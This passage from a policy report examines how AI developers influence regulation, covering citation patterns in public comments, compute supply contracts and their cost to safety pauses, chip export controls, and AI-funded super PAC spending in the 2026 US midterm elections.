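They then used a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to extract each sentence that cited a source, and the source itself. To check the model's accuracy, they marked 4,813 items by hand in 101 documents. The model found 81% to 90% of the items, depending on their type, and about four-fifths of what it extracted was correct. Fixed rules sorted most of the sources into research articles, government documents, legal sources and websites. Claude Opus 5 classified many of the rest by searching the web, and 620 of the 623 classifications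 that people checked were right.

The table compares how many sources each group cited in comments of equal length, with businesses set at 1. An asterisk marks a figure that is not clearly different from the one for businesses.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Government documents | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1* | 2.3 | 3.3 |
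| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Universities | 2.4 | About 8 | 1.6* | 1.2* |

Businesses mostly cited websites, with 83% fewer citations to research articles and 94% fewer to legal sources. Only individuals cited fewer sources overall. But companies may leave some of the citing to their trade associations, which cited many more laws and government documents, so industry as a whole supplies more evidence than businesses' own citations suggest.

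Of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis, 56% cited their own organization's work at least once, but 38 of them accounted for 55% of all such citations. These 38 were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. Tran and colleagues had expected businesses to cite themselves more often than other commenters did, as food companies had in an earlier study, but found no reliable difference.

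The businesses' own research was less likely to have been peer reviewed. Of the research articles by their own staff that businesses cited, 64% were preprints (papers posted before review), compared with 38.5% for universities. The business figure is based on only 117 citations, and Tran and colleagues treat it as a lead for further study.

### Why comments may miss the influence

Tran and colleagues were testing an idea from the legal scholar Wagner's *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). Wagner defines "information capture" as the use of excessive information to gain control over a regulatory decision. American law requires agencies to consider everything people submit but does little to limit its length. A well-funded group can therefore send more material than officials have time to digest. Poorer groups can't afford to read and answer it all, so they drop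 out, and the agency hears mostly from one side. This can happen even if officials are determined to resist pressure and nobody planned to overwhelm them.

Because business comments cited fewer sources than most others, Tran and colleagues find little support for capture through comments alone.

However, comparing comments of equal length leaves out part of what worries Wagner. Suppose a company sends 100 pages with 100 citations, and a university sends 10 pages with 24. The university cites 2.4 times as much per page, but the company has sent about four times as many sources and ten times as much text. A company can also overwhelm officials with technical detail that has no citations.

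Besides comments, Wagner describes channels such as phone calls, meetings and follow-up memos. Wagner and two colleagues studied all of these in *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), which covers air pollution standards for more than 100 industries. Before the Environmental Protection Agency published a proposal, it had an average of 84 informal contacts with industry per rule and 0.7 with public interest groups, a ratio of 120 to 1. In the public comments that followed, the ratio was about 20 to 1, so counting only the comments would greatly underestimate the imbalance.

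After the comment period, changes to the rules favored industry by four to one. This doesn't prove that industry's private contact with officials caused the changes, since factories know the most about their own emissions and may have corrected real mistakes. But AI developers have a similar advantage in knowledge, so they may have just as much private contact with officials.

At least some important discussions about AI happen in private. In August 2026, the Trump administration told a handful of technology companies that it would not publish its new framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models, Semafor reported. Only participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, would see the details, according to AI Now Institute. The secrecy worried companies that had not been briefed. We don't know whether the participating companies influenced the framework,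 and no study of public comments could detect it if they did.

### Whether to wait for better evidence

Casper and colleagues argue that a demand for more evidence can delay regulation indefinitely when the industry being regulated controls much of the evidence. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used this tactic for decades. In 1965, for example, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". Casper and colleagues compare his statement to a 2024 letter in which members of Congress made a similar argument against SB 1047. The resemblance is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that the letter was wrong, because people also ask for evidence when a risk really is doubtful.

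Their argument about missing evidence is more convincing. Suppose a dangerous model causes ten serious incidents a year, and the public has a 5% chance of hearing about each one. The chance that it hears about none is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so a year without reported incidents is weak evidence that a model is safe. If a law raised the chance of disclosure to 80%, the chance of hearing about none would fall to about one in ten million, and a year without reports would be strong evidence.

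Casper and colleagues therefore separate two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how developers work, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules now, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, including government registration of models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protections.

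Companies may respond by writing less down. Lawyers already advise them not to record dangers in documents that could end up in court. Casper and colleagues propose letting courts compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors, so that an unusually thin set would count against the company.

People who want evidence first reply that strict rules based on guesses may restrict useful technology without making anyone safer. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz wants regulators to establish AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems, before they depart from current rules. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe aren't meaningful, because there are no past cases to calibrate them against. Such caution can be sensible. For example, a developer could have obeyed OpenAI's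 proposed limits on training loss and still built far more capable models.

The two sides are fairly close. The 17 researchers wanted strong evidence for "highly committal" policies, but they also called for incident reporting and monitoring. One of them, Fei-Fei Li, later helped lead the expert group that Governor Newsom set up after vetoing SB 1047. That group urged legislators to require more transparency from developers, as the news site LAist reported, and SB 53 followed. Most of SB 53's duties are process rules. So the two sides now disagree mainly about substantive rules, such as a power to block releases, and how much evidence governments should need before adopting them.

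### What would settle the dispute

The incident reports that the new state laws require will provide a partial test. If they reveal many serious incidents that developers had kept quiet, Casper and colleagues will have been right that the public evidence was misleading. If they reveal very few, and whistleblowers and outside evaluators don't find others, the case for waiting will be stronger. Comparing evaluators' full findings with the versions that companies let them publish would also help, and a regulator could do this confidentially to protect trade secrets.

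Incident reports can't settle everything, because a catastrophe may have no smaller incidents before it. Experiments may also be inconclusive, as Anthropic's trial on biological risk was. People who want evidence before strict rules should therefore say in advance which results would persuade them to support such rules, and when they expect those results. If no feasible experiment could persuade them, they are arguing against strict rules altogether. Supporters of strict rules should likewise say which results would lead them to repeal the rules.

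## How far do developers control their supply of computing power?

Universities can't build frontier models largely because they lack compute, and developers are short of it too. Developers rent most of their chips from other companies, some of which sell competing models. But they place such large orders that suppliers borrow money and build new data centers to meet the demand, so developers also help determine how much computing power exists.

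### Who depends on whom

| Stage | Main suppliers | Why it is hard to go elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia and AMD, plus Google and Amazon with their own chips | Software written for one kind of chip needs a lot of work to run well on another |
| Manufacturing | TSMC in Taiwan, using machines from ASML in the Netherlands | Nobody else makes the most advanced chips in similar volume |
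| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | These three make nearly all of the very fast memory that AI chips need |
| Packaging (joining processors to memory) | Mostly TSMC | New packaging plants take years to build |
| Data centers | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle, SpaceX and others | Few companies can finance and run such large sites |
| Electricity | Utilities and grid operators | A site usually has only one local grid to connect to |

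A shortage at any stage delays the rest. Processors can't be used until a plant joins them to memory, and a data center can't run until a utility connects it to the grid.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft each rent computing power to Anthropic, own shares in it, buy its models and compete with it. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned about these suppliers in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. Anthropic said they could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn things about its business that help them compete. SpaceX also rents chips to Anthropic while training its own Grok models.

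Anthropic has responded much as resource dependence theory would predict, by finding more suppliers. It spent years writing software that moves work between four kinds of chips. It is also setting up its own data centers. Partners will find the land and power, and rent will total $125.2 billion over five-year leases.

### How an order becomes a data center

Developers have to order capacity before they know how much they will need. Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic will lose customers to competitors if it orders too little and may not be able to pay if it orders too much. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), he said the company plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile, so it expects growth to exceed that scenario about nine times in ten.

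Once a developer signs a contract, the supplier can show banks and investors that it will have a customer, and it then raises money, orders chips and builds. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) lists $730.4 billion of signed contracts for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic. Microsoft, the next largest buyer, has $70.9 billion. The tally counts optional maximums at full value, so actual spending could be much lower, but the two developers account for most of these orders.

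Developers also influence which chips suppliers make. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it would design its own chip with Broadcom, and Anthropic has helped Amazon develop its Trainium chips. According to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*, Broadcom will also supply Anthropic with Google's chips from 2027, enough to draw about 3.5 gigawatts of electricity. A large nuclear reactor produces roughly one gigawatt.

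Some suppliers reward developers with shares for buying their chips. In October 2025, AMD agreed to let OpenAI buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each. OpenAI earns the right to buy them in stages, as it buys AMD's chips and AMD's share price rises. Other suppliers invest in a developer, which then spends the money on their products. Critics call such deals circular, because a supplier that pays its own customers can make demand look stronger than it is.

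### OpenAI's contract with Oracle

*Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts* (Scott, 2026) reports that OpenAI has agreed to buy $300 billion of computing power from the cloud company Oracle over five years, an average of $60 billion a year. Oracle raises the money, buys the chips from Nvidia, runs the data centers and rents the capacity to OpenAI.

Investors doubted that Oracle could pay for all this. In November 2026 it raised $20 billion and declared its OpenAI contract fully funded (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). Oracle said the funding includes vendor financing, which is credit from its own suppliers. It also said construction was nearly complete at its campus in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI trained its Astra-6 model. The next campus, Shackelford, had all its permits and was due to receive Nvidia's newest chips within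 weeks.

OpenAI and Oracle depend on each other much as General Motors and Fisher Body did. OpenAI needs Oracle to finish its data centers on time, and Oracle has borrowed heavily to serve OpenAI. Every AI contract that AIStockWire lists for Oracle is with OpenAI, so it seems unlikely that Oracle would have built on this scale without it. This is the clearest case of a developer adding to the world's supply of compute, since Google, Amazon and Microsoft would have built many data centers for their own use anyway.

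OpenAI had not made its own public filing by mid-November, and the terms on which it could cancel most of its contracts are unknown. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI or Oracle would bear the loss if OpenAI decided it needed less computing power.

### Anthropic's contract with Amazon

Anthropic's obligations are much clearer because it had to describe them to investors. In April 2026 it agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity on Trainium chips. If it spends less, it must pay the difference. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic can leave only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach.

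Amazon also bought about $5 billion of Anthropic's shares in April and will provide up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as the computing capacity arrives. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the offer of more money expires in May 2029, thirty months after Anthropic's stock market listing. The deal is therefore partly circular, but even the full $20 billion would cover only 18% of the minimum that Anthropic owes Amazon, and Anthropic has to find the other $90 billion elsewhere.

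Broadcom's arrangement is closer to what the critics describe. The company will accept up to $42 billion in notes (promises to pay later) instead of cash rent for its chips. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that the interest is normally 9% a year, added to the debt every quarter. At that rate, $1 billion of rent would become a debt of about $1.56 billion after five years.

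Anthropic can leave some of its contracts much more easily than others. The table combines Zinner's account with later figures from Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
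| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in early 2027 |

Anthropic owes $276.2 billion under the first three contracts, whether or not it uses the chips. In its November 10 filing, it put its total purchase and lease obligations at $900.9 billion. Of this, $70.7 billion is due within a year of September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030.

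Anthropic's deal with SpaceX has grown quickly. In May it was worth $1.25 billion a month, according to a SpaceX filing quoted in Willison (2026). By October, Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity was ready. But SpaceX can end the deal on 90 days' notice and could then use the chips to train Grok.

### What the companies wanted from governments

American companies disagree about chip exports. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule limiting how many advanced chips most countries could buy. Nvidia attacked the rule, while Anthropic asked the new Trump administration to keep and tighten it. The administration scrapped it in May. In July, days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump, Nvidia announced that it could again sell China the H20, a chip it had weakened to comply with earlier controls. That December, Trump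 agreed to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200, provided the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

Nvidia got much of what it asked for in 2025, and Anthropic did not. The meeting makes it plausible that Nvidia influenced the outcome, but some officials already believed that selling chips to China would keep the country dependent on American technology.

The next major change went against Nvidia. Chinese developers had been renting its chips in overseas data centers, which let them use the chips without importing any. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires a license for advanced chips going to data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. *The Business Times*, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects to take a year or more between major models, twice as long as now,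 if it loses this access completely. American developers benefit from the rule, and Amodei has long argued for tight controls. That doesn't show that they caused it, because the government had its own security reasons.

Export controls can also harm the companies that favor them. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay from June 2026, recounts how the Commerce Department used its export powers that month to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most powerful models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models worldwide. Amazon's chief executive had brought the White House a report of a way around the models' safeguards, which prompted the ban. Amazon was by then Anthropic's supplier, investor, customer and competitor.

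The developers and the Trump administration mostly agree on permits and power. In March 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic asked for faster approval of data centers and power lines, and Anthropic wanted 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027. In July, Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centers. But he had promised to expand energy production before either company asked, so their requests may have made little difference. Faster federal permits would also solve only part of the problem, because local governments approve most buildings and voters have turned against data centers.

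Requests for public money met more resistance. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers, servers and grid equipment. The following week, its finance chief suggested the government could act as a "backstop" for the industry's borrowing. A public backlash led Altman to say within two days that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees, and David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout.

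Culpepper's theory fits this fairly well. Developers have had the most success with private contracts, which few voters follow, while the idea of a bailout, which anyone can understand, failed almost immediately. Export controls fit the theory less well. Few voters follow them either, but no company could count on winning, because companies disagreed about the controls and officials had strong views of their own.

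### What money can't speed up

A signed contract doesn't guarantee a developer electricity. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency said that delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment limit the growth of data centers. It judged that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can support.

One of the largest projects is a 10-gigawatt campus that OpenAI leased in August from SB Energy, a company owned by the Japanese investor SoftBank (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). If it ran at full power all year, it would use about 88 terawatt-hours of electricity, or 18% of what all the world's data centers used in 2025.

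Even the biggest suppliers of computing power run late. Microsoft told investors in October that some of the capacity it rents from others was arriving later than planned. Anthropic's contract with Microsoft protects it from paying for capacity that never arrives, but Anthropic would still be without the chips.

A large order from a developer leads to more chips when packaging plants have spare capacity, but when the plants are full, it mostly takes chips from other buyers, and smaller laboratories and universities have to wait longer. Over several years, high demand should cause suppliers to build more plants, so the largest developers have more influence over the supply of compute in 2030 than over next year's supply.

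### What a three-month delay costs

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that, because of Anthropic's contractual commitments, a pause would no longer only halt growth but could become "a contract problem with the company's largest financial partners". The same contracts also affect much shorter delays.

Suppose a developer has revenue of $17 billion a quarter and a compute bill of $10 billion, which is close to Anthropic's position in the third quarter of 2026. It expects a new model to raise revenue to $21 billion next quarter and has ordered capacity that will raise the bill to $13 billion. Then it finds a problem in safety testing and delays the model by three months.

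| Next quarter, in billions of dollars | Revenue | Compute bill | Left over | Cost of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release on time | 21 | 13 | 8 | None |
| Delay, and postpone the new capacity | 17 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Delay, with the new capacity already committed | 17 | 13 | 4 | 4 |
| Delay, and use the committed capacity to serve more customers | 19 | 13 | 6 | 2 |

The delay would cost $1 billion under a flexible contract, but it costs $4 billion under a fixed one. The extra $3 billion comes from a contract the developer itself signed, perhaps years before it knew about the problem. So when a developer says it can't afford to slow down, part of the pressure comes from its own earlier decisions.

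The last row shows that a developer can recover some of the cost, because a contract for computing power fixes the bill but leaves the developer some choice about how to use the chips. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose slowing AI development by shifting compute from research to serving customers. In their illustration, the share of a company's compute used to make models more capable falls from 64% to 19%, while the share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%. An independent auditor would check the figures. They estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year, but they think this would probably not be enough to prevent disaster. The plan also requires customers to more than double their use of existing models, and the price might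 have to fall a long way for that to happen.

Anthropic could easily afford the delay in the example, since $4 billion is about 3% of the $131.9 billion it had in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Large contracts don't rule out a short pause either. OpenAI had the largest commitments of any developer when it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September.

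A long pause would be harder to afford. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level until the end of 2030, the company would take in about $288 billion, which is $163 billion less than the obligations due by then, not counting salaries. It could just about cover that gap with its savings and the money from its share offering. But revenue probably wouldn't hold steady while rivals improved, because Anthropic's customers can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

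A pause could also delay some of Anthropic's financing when it was most needed. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, but it can defer some of this if Anthropic misses certain revenue targets. Anthropic says it has always exceeded these targets, but it might miss them if it stopped releasing models.

Shareholders have limited power to stop Anthropic from delaying a model. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each in November, according to the Associated Press, but the buyers got little control. Under Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by Anthropic's founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can choose most of the board. Anthropic is also legally required to balance profit against the responsible development of AI. Investors who dislike a delay therefore can't vote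 to release the model, though they can sell their shares, which would make it harder for Anthropic to raise money. The founders can outvote the shareholders, but that doesn't let them cancel a contract with Amazon.

### Would less compute mean less influence?

Developers reply that a company without compute can't influence anything, much as Anthropic argued that a company that paused alone would lose its influence. Filters and safety research need chips too. Amodei also argues that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits. By this reasoning, Anthropic needs its contracts to be able to improve anything at all. A developer that waited for fully flexible terms might also lose the capacity to rivals.

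This is a good argument for having a lot of compute, but it doesn't justify every term in the contracts. The SpaceX deal shows that a developer can get a lot of capacity and still be free to leave after a few months. SpaceX can leave too, so Anthropic may well be right to want something more secure for most of its needs. But Anthropic could also ask for the right to postpone deliveries after a serious safety finding, or to rent spare capacity to others. When it plans for slow growth, it could also assume a six-month pause.

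Such terms would matter most for Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The forecaster Eli Lifland, who thinks companies should pause AI research as soon as possible, writes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. If Anthropic stopped tomorrow, it would still owe Google, Amazon and Microsoft most of the $276.2 billion. It could pay some of this by selling existing models, but each new contract it can't get out of makes the promise more expensive to keep.

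Anthropic seems to be planning for growth. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the filing that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless AI speeds up AI development, and that it will need still more compute. Investors can see roughly how much of its spending Anthropic could postpone, because the filing sets out when it may cancel its contracts, but they can't see this for most of OpenAI's contracts.

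## Can developers move public opinion and elections?

Local opposition can stop a data center even after a developer has signed a contract for it. In November 2026, American voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Developers and their investors had spent more on politics than ever before, so the year's results are a reasonable test of what their money can do. It could change what people think about AI, or it could help elect friendly politicians without changing public opinion.

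### How companies try to persuade people

Advertising is the most familiar way to influence public opinion. OpenAI bought its first Super Bowl ad in February 2025, and Meta later ran television ads about an Iowa town that had welcomed its data center. Executives also get a lot of free publicity. In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They have also promised cures for diseases, and in 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years.

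These warnings may have persuaded the public more than some of the industry wanted. Rick Claypool of the campaign group Public Citizen told Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, that the companies had underestimated how much people dislike data centers and AI systems that supposedly will "automate jobs and maybe kill us all". If he is right, developers moved public opinion toward fear of their own products. An executive who sincerely believes the warnings might accept that result.

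Lobbying officials directly costs much less than trying to sway the public and elections. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and Anthropic reported $720,000, up from $280,000. The larger sums go to advocacy groups, many of which can keep their donors secret, and to super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not give to candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies, executives and investors had given such groups over $180 million by late September. It argues that companies in an industry that spends this heavily "tend to get the policies they bought and paid for".

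### Two rival networks

Most of the election money went through two networks that want different laws.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Launched | August 2025 | A few months later |
| Main known donors | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna; the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders | Anthropic, which gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit; Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million |
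| Aim | Light regulation and one national standard | Stronger safeguards, and no federal override of state laws without adequate federal rules |
| Group that backs Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Group that backs Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |

*Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each, and the Brockmans gave $25 million. Brockman's support is awkward for OpenAI because in November he joined Altman in backing common limits on training, while the network he funds opposes rules that would "constrain" innovation.

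The two networks agree on more than their rivalry suggests. According to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office, both support some safeguards and want to protect children online. They disagree most about whether a federal law should override state laws.

In February 2026, Anthropic made its first gift of $20 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, on condition that the group not spend it on elections. Anthropic said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others wrote AI policy, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). In July, Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026) described the gift as restricted to policy education.

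This condition is weaker than it sounds because the nonprofit also funds super PACs. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found that it had given them $24.3 million. If the nonprofit followed Anthropic's condition, that money came from other donors, but outsiders can't check because the nonprofit doesn't have to name its donors.

Even a group that follows such a condition exactly can end up spending more on elections. Suppose it has $20 million from other donors and plans to spend half on education and half on elections. Then Anthropic gives it $20 million for education only. The group can now move the $10 million it had planned to spend on education to elections, which doubles its election spending without using any of Anthropic's money. Anthropic could have prevented this by also asking the group to keep its election budget the same.

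Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

### Why the totals differ

News reports gave very different figures for AI money in the election, mostly because they counted different things on different dates. Leading the Future's own April figure, reported in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), includes affiliated groups. The lowest spending total is in Gage's guide *The AI Factions* (2026), which uses a tracker run by the publication Transformer. Sataua uses Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White.

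| Amount | What it counts | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Over $180 million | Gifts from the AI industry to super PACs and nonprofits (Campaign Legal Center) | September |
| Over $140 million | Money raised by Leading the Future and affiliated groups, by its own account (Axios) | April |
| $125 million | Gifts to Leading the Future's network from the Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders (Koltai) | November |
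| Over $75 million | Money raised by Leading the Future, from federal filings (Michigan Public) | June |
| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats (Sataua) | November |
| $72.3 million | Spending by AI-focused super PACs, from federal filings (Gage) | November |

The first four rows count money that groups received, much of which they never spent on a race. Transfers can also inflate a total. By early November, Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million, but $40 million of that went to its own two arms, so adding the arms' advertising to the $52 million would count the same dollars twice.

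The two spending totals are fairly close. South Carolina's Senate race accounts for $1.6 million of the difference, where one tracker put the network's spending at $4.8 million and the other at $3.2 million.

By Gage's count, groups that want stronger rules, or that attack the industry's political money, spent most of the $72.3 million. They spent $44.4 million, and groups that want lighter rules spent $27.9 million.

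### The Bores primary

The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, was a candidate. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. By Sledge's slightly lower count, the two networks spent $21.3 million on this one candidate, 42% of their primary spending.

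Bores lost, but his defeat is hard to call a victory for Leading the Future. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) notes that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores also had nearly twice as much AI money on his side, so he should have won if that money had decided the race. Leading the Future did not publicly celebrate his defeat, which a critic quoted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) took as a sign that the network knew it was not responsible.

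The attacks may even have helped Bores's cause. He told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", though he had an obvious reason to say this after losing.

### The general election

After June, both networks became much more cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and ended with just over $20 million unspent.

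The network's largest spending on a competitive race was the $4.8 million its groups spent to support Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1% to 46.7%. Republicans backed by the network also lost close House races in Montana and North Carolina. Gage counts all three races as competitive, while Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, counts only South Carolina.

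Public First did better, and one of its candidates, Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat in California. But Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and party explains the results better than AI policy does. This table covers the 13 candidates Gage names when describing the two networks' results, and leaves out Leading the Future's wins in safe seats.

| Backed by | Democrats who won | Republicans who won |
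|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Public First | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 |

A guess that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose would have been right about 12 of the 13 candidates. In Florida's 25th district, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat the Republican backed by Public First, even though Public First spent more than three times as much.

The same problem affects the more dramatic statistics. Two other groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, set out to make AI money a political liability, and all 11 of their general election targets lost. However, Senator Jon Husted of Ohio was on both lists, and nearly all the other targets were Republicans too. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated 13 of the first 15 defeated House Republicans (87%) as "AI boosters", but this figure means little without the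 share of boosters among the Republicans who kept their seats. If that share was also around 87%, the figure is no evidence that supporting AI hurt the losers.

The ballot measures are much better evidence, because people were voting on data centers rather than on candidates from a party. Voters in Edgewater, Florida, put a data center ban in the city's charter, and voters in Perry, Ohio, placed limits on large operators that seek tax breaks, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). Almost 20 of the measures were in Ohio. Campaigners probably chose places where they expected to win, so 40 of 41 overstates how unpopular data centers are across the country. But Gallup found in May that seven in ten Americans would oppose a data center in their area, so the opposition in these towns was not unusual.

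### Why losing a race might still pay

A super PAC can fail to defeat a candidate and still frighten other politicians. Sledge describes the strategy, which AI groups copied from the cryptocurrency industry: build a huge fund, use it to punish candidates who support unwelcome rules, and give money to possible allies in both parties. If $8 million of attack ads persuades ten other legislators to drop their AI bills, the super PAC has spent its money well even if the target wins. The fund can have the same effect before the super PAC buys any ads.

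Spending on safe seats may also make sense, because the winners may be more willing to meet the people who helped them, and the wins improve the group's record. The crypto network Fairshake boasted of winning about 92% of its races in 2026. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. White argues that much of these groups' leverage comes from lawmakers' fear of their dominance, and that the losses have reduced that fear.

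Some evidence suggests that the AI industry's political spending has not frightened legislators much. Leading the Future spent on races in Illinois in 2026, yet the Illinois House passed its frontier AI bill unanimously that year. In Utah, Doug Fiefia won a state Senate race while attacking AI super PACs, after the White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill. Members of Congress have introduced three major AI bills. But these examples don't show whether fear kept legislators from introducing other bills or led them to weaken the ones they did introduce.

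Hashim expects Congress to be less afraid of the industry's super PACs after November. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future says it is planning for several elections, including 2028. It may need more time, or it may be unwilling to admit that it wasted the money.

### What the public thinks

Americans became more worried about AI well before these super PACs existed. The Pew Research Center found that 37% were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021, 52% in 2023 and 50% in 2025. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. In March 2026, 57% of voters told NBC News that AI's risks outweigh its benefits.

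However, people who dislike AI may not vote on it. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that AI had risen more in importance than any other issue in a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, but still ranked only 29th of 39. In November, 56% of voters in NBC's exit poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote.

The exit poll seems to contradict the survey because the two asked different questions. A voter can call six issues "major" without putting any of them first, and NBC asked about data centers as well as AI. Attention probably also rose between June and November. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and governors' races in which Democrats or their allies ran ads about holding technology companies to account, at a cost of about $60 million. It found two such ads in total from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against large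 technology companies and wants Democrats to keep running these ads, but political campaigns usually test a message before spending this much on it.

### Do the ads change anyone's mind?

Most of the super PACs' ads provide no evidence on whether a pro-AI message works. Koltai analyzed more than 300 online video ad campaigns and found that the ads often did not mention AI. Leading the Future praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that American Mission spent about $372,000 on an ad for Gober that referred only to technology investment to "defeat China". Gober won the nomination. Public First's groups also praised or criticized Trump depending on the audience.

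This keeps voters' attention off AI, which fits Culpepper's theory and is a sensible way to help a friendly candidate when AI is unpopular. It fails when an opponent makes the money the issue, as Andrews did.

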